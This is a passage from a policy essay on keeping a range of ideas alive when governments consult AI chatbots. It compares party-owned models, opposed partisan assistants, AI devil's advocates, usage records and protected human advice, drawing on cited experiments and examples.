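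Consulting several models widens the range of policy ideas across offices only if the offices choose different models. Twenty ministries that all consult the same three chatbots, for example, still share the same AI advisers.

A political party could instead have its own adviser, built on its manifestos, its past debates and the research it has paid for. These documents would have to supply different arguments, because telling a general model to speak for the party would not be enough. In the DOCKETBench test, similar instructions changed models' conclusions more than their arguments. The evidence that specialised models widen the range of ideas is also weak, since the variety of ClimateGPT's answers may have had other causes.

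Such an adviser would probably narrow the range inside the party's own office, because its library would contain few good arguments for the other side. But it could protect the range across parties. For example, a party with a tradition of housing cooperatives would keep seeing them among its options even if general chatbots rarely mentioned them. Parties also have other reasons to want such an adviser, including privacy and a consistent message. As with think tanks, though, the richest organisations could afford the best advisers.

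### Assistants that take sides

Another proposal is to give one person two assistants with opposite political leanings. Lai, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust* (2025). About 2,500 participants in randomised trials evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o, some neutral and some with a political leaning.

People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their own evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefit was greater when the assistant's politics opposed theirs. One likely reason is that people argue more with a slanted answer than with a neutral one, which they tend to accept.

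The participants did not recognise this benefit. They underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones, so people who chose an assistant by how helpful it seemed would tend to choose the less useful one. Working with two assistants, one leaning to each side of the participant's own view, closed this gap between perceived and actual performance. For a centrist minister, that would mean one assistant to her left and one to her right.

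This is the best experimental support for any arrangement that uses AI alone, and it fits the theoretical result that a second expert helps most when biased in the opposite direction from the first. But the trials measured how well people evaluated information, not how many policies they considered.

Using a single partisan assistant also looks riskier for policy choices than for judging information. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, partisan chatbots shifted how people divided a city budget, and a budget has no correct answer that would show people they had shifted too far. Consulting an opposing assistant as well therefore matters more for policy choices.

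*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay whose author discloses consulting income from Meta, proposes that users should choose a declared leaning instead of letting a chatbot guess one. It considers three designs:

- A chatbot gives a neutral answer, then offers a deeper analysis from a named political viewpoint. This is the least disruptive design, but users may seldom accept the offer.
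- It shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and someone has to decide which viewpoints to include.
- Users pick a viewpoint before they start. This makes the choice explicit, but may leave them in an echo chamber if they never change it.

The side-by-side design is the most useful for a minister because it doesn't depend on her wanting to hear the other side. The essay suggests that political groups could help create the viewpoints that represent them, which would make caricature less likely. Their involvement could also give small parties a place in advice that reaches their rivals, if whoever runs the system includes them.

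Companies may not want to offer paired partisan assistants. The essay reports joint research in which Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. A company that follows its customers' ratings would therefore offer neutral answers, even if paired assistants helped customers think better.

### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

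A leader could also assign an AI to argue against whatever her team has decided. Psychologists have long studied people in this role, known as devil's advocates, and Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that they are a poor substitute for people who actually disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments, which concerned how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant learned that two other people also favoured a low amount. In some groups, another person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the dissenter's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue for it. The arguments were identical in both cases because the experimenters had written them in advance.

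Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, whereas sincere dissent encouraged them to think in different directions. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) also counted and rated the solutions people produced. They varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and whether it matched the assigned one. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the position he argued.

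Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending. This is a problem for AI, because everyone in the room knows that the chatbot was told to criticise the plan.

Formal criticism can still have some value. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The experiment compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

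AI may also play devil's advocate better than a person who dislikes the role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold. It also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions.

Hierarchy makes the task harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

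Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send GPT-4o private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
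|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI's counterarguments largely failed to change those decisions. One senior said of the AI, "I just kind of ignored it". Juniors liked having another critic in the discussion, but their ratings of how well the group considered diverse opinions did not rise significantly. The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel worse because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas.

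This resembles Nemeth's result with the roles reversed. A junior's sincere objection had less influence because it seemed to come from a machine. An official who voices her doubts through a chatbot to avoid offending a minister may give the minister an excuse to ignore them.

Each version with AI had only 12 juniors, and the seniors had instructions to be cautious, so a cabinet might behave differently. But the juniors were happier even though the decisions didn't change, which should worry anyone who wants more options to reach a leader. A minister could install an AI critic, let her staff feel that their concerns had been raised, and still do what she had always intended. Groups may also tire of using an AI critic. A junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) thought it better to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took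 less energy.

### Rules, records and human advice

Institutions can require some of these habits. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Most concern errors and responsibility. Rigour, for instance, means checking a model's claims against original sources, and accountability means a named person answers for each decision.

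Under the principle of fairness, policymakers should identify at each stage which groups, ideas and perspectives the model has under-represented, then look for them elsewhere. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow without already knowing what is missing. Northland's minister, for example, would need somebody who remembered the vacant-land tax. The principle of control helps because it includes keeping the ability to do the work without the model.

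*Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025), a guide from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, sorts government uses of language models into four levels, from basic tasks to critical decisions, with safeguards for each. Its approach is to use models to "inform, not determine" decisions, but a minister can follow that rule and still choose from a list that a chatbot has shortened. The guide also suggests that departments start with tasks where they can easily measure success, such as analysing consultation responses. Departments can easily measure how fast the analysis is, but it can leave out an unusual proposal from a single respondent without anybody noticing.

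AlgorithmWatch is working on three principles that address this more directly. Officials should treat an AI's output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. Their organisation should have them record and discuss their experiences together. AlgorithmWatch criticises rules that only require a "human in the loop", because an official can comply by skimming an answer and approving it.

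It also calls for safeguards that compare AI use across officials, because no single reviewer can detect convergence. If twenty departments recorded their prompts, the options they received and the model version they used, an auditor could calculate the effective number of options across all of them. The version matters because a new model can drop an idea such as nuclear power or bring it back.

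The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)* tells people who write public service content to keep a record of their prompts and outputs. It is less settled whether outsiders could see such records. According to *A State of the Art Welcome*, Washington State's legislature is redrafting its AI policy, partly to decide whether staff prompts are public records. Publishing the records would let journalists and opponents see which options a leader received. It could also lead officials to use AI on their own phones, where their prompts and outputs would not be archived.

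Keeping some advice human is probably the most reliable protection. A government could have its officials list options before they consult a chatbot, pay for research staff in opposition parties, or guarantee unions and tenants' associations a hearing. These people know things that aren't in any model's training text, and they believe what they argue, which Nemeth's experiments suggest is important. They also disagree with each other for reasons of their own, which helps preserve ideological competition. This arrangement is also the most expensive, and a finance ministry that bought AI to save money will be tempted to cut it.

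The table gives a rough judgement of where each arrangement would help, since no experiment has compared them directly.

| Arrangement | Range within one office | Range across offices | Who has reason to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival options and several prompts | Wider | Little change | Any official with time to read |
| Models from several makers | Somewhat wider | Wider if offices choose differently | Large ministries, smaller suppliers |
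| Party-owned models | Often narrower | Wider | Parties with money |
| Two opposed assistants | Probably wider | Little change | Leaders who care more about accuracy than comfort |
| AI devil's advocate | Slightly wider at best | Little change | Leaders who already want criticism |
| Shared records of use | Little direct change | Makes narrowing visible | Auditors, parliaments, journalists |
| Protected human advice | Wider | Wider | Parties and groups that fear exclusion |

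A leader can easily widen the range of ideas she considers. Protecting the range across offices is harder, because a minister who uses an unusual model gains little from it herself. Most of the benefit goes to other people, as governments as a whole consider more ideas. The job therefore falls to bodies with a wider responsibility, such as parliaments, or to parties that want to be different for their own reasons.

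### Letting bad ideas back in

Any arrangement that widens the range of ideas will also let in some bad ones. In February 2026 Al Novstrup, a South Dakota representative, spoke for a bill to make ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine easier to obtain. Some people promote the drugs as treatments for Covid-19, although the US drug regulator has not approved them for that. Novstrup said he was not qualified to judge, then read out parts of an AI summary about prescribing drugs for unapproved uses. Campaigners had already put the idea on the agenda, but a chatbot that can produce arguments for any side made it easier to defend.

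More proposals also mean more work for the people who check them. The head of South Dakota's legislative research office told Hult that a chatbot had cited a state law that didn't exist, then attributed it to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. The lawyers who draft bills for the U.S. House of Representatives now spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

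Suppose AI gives a government 100 extra ideas, of which ten are good. If the government's reviewers approve 80 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones, eight good ideas and nine bad ones will get through. If better reviewers approve only 2 per cent of the bad ones, about two will get through, along with the same eight good ones. The extra variety is worth much more to a government with the better reviewers. A government that has replaced its reviewers with the chatbot that supplied the ideas may be worse off than one with either group of reviewers.

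Reviewers can't rule out an option on evidence alone when the question is one of values, such as whether rural clinics should get money that would save more lives in the city.

Wrong ideas can be useful while people are still deliberating. Nemeth points to experiments in which a single dissenter freed others to disagree with the majority, even when the dissenter was mistaken. A minister can get that benefit without adopting the mistaken idea, as long as someone on her staff has the knowledge and time to explain why it is wrong.
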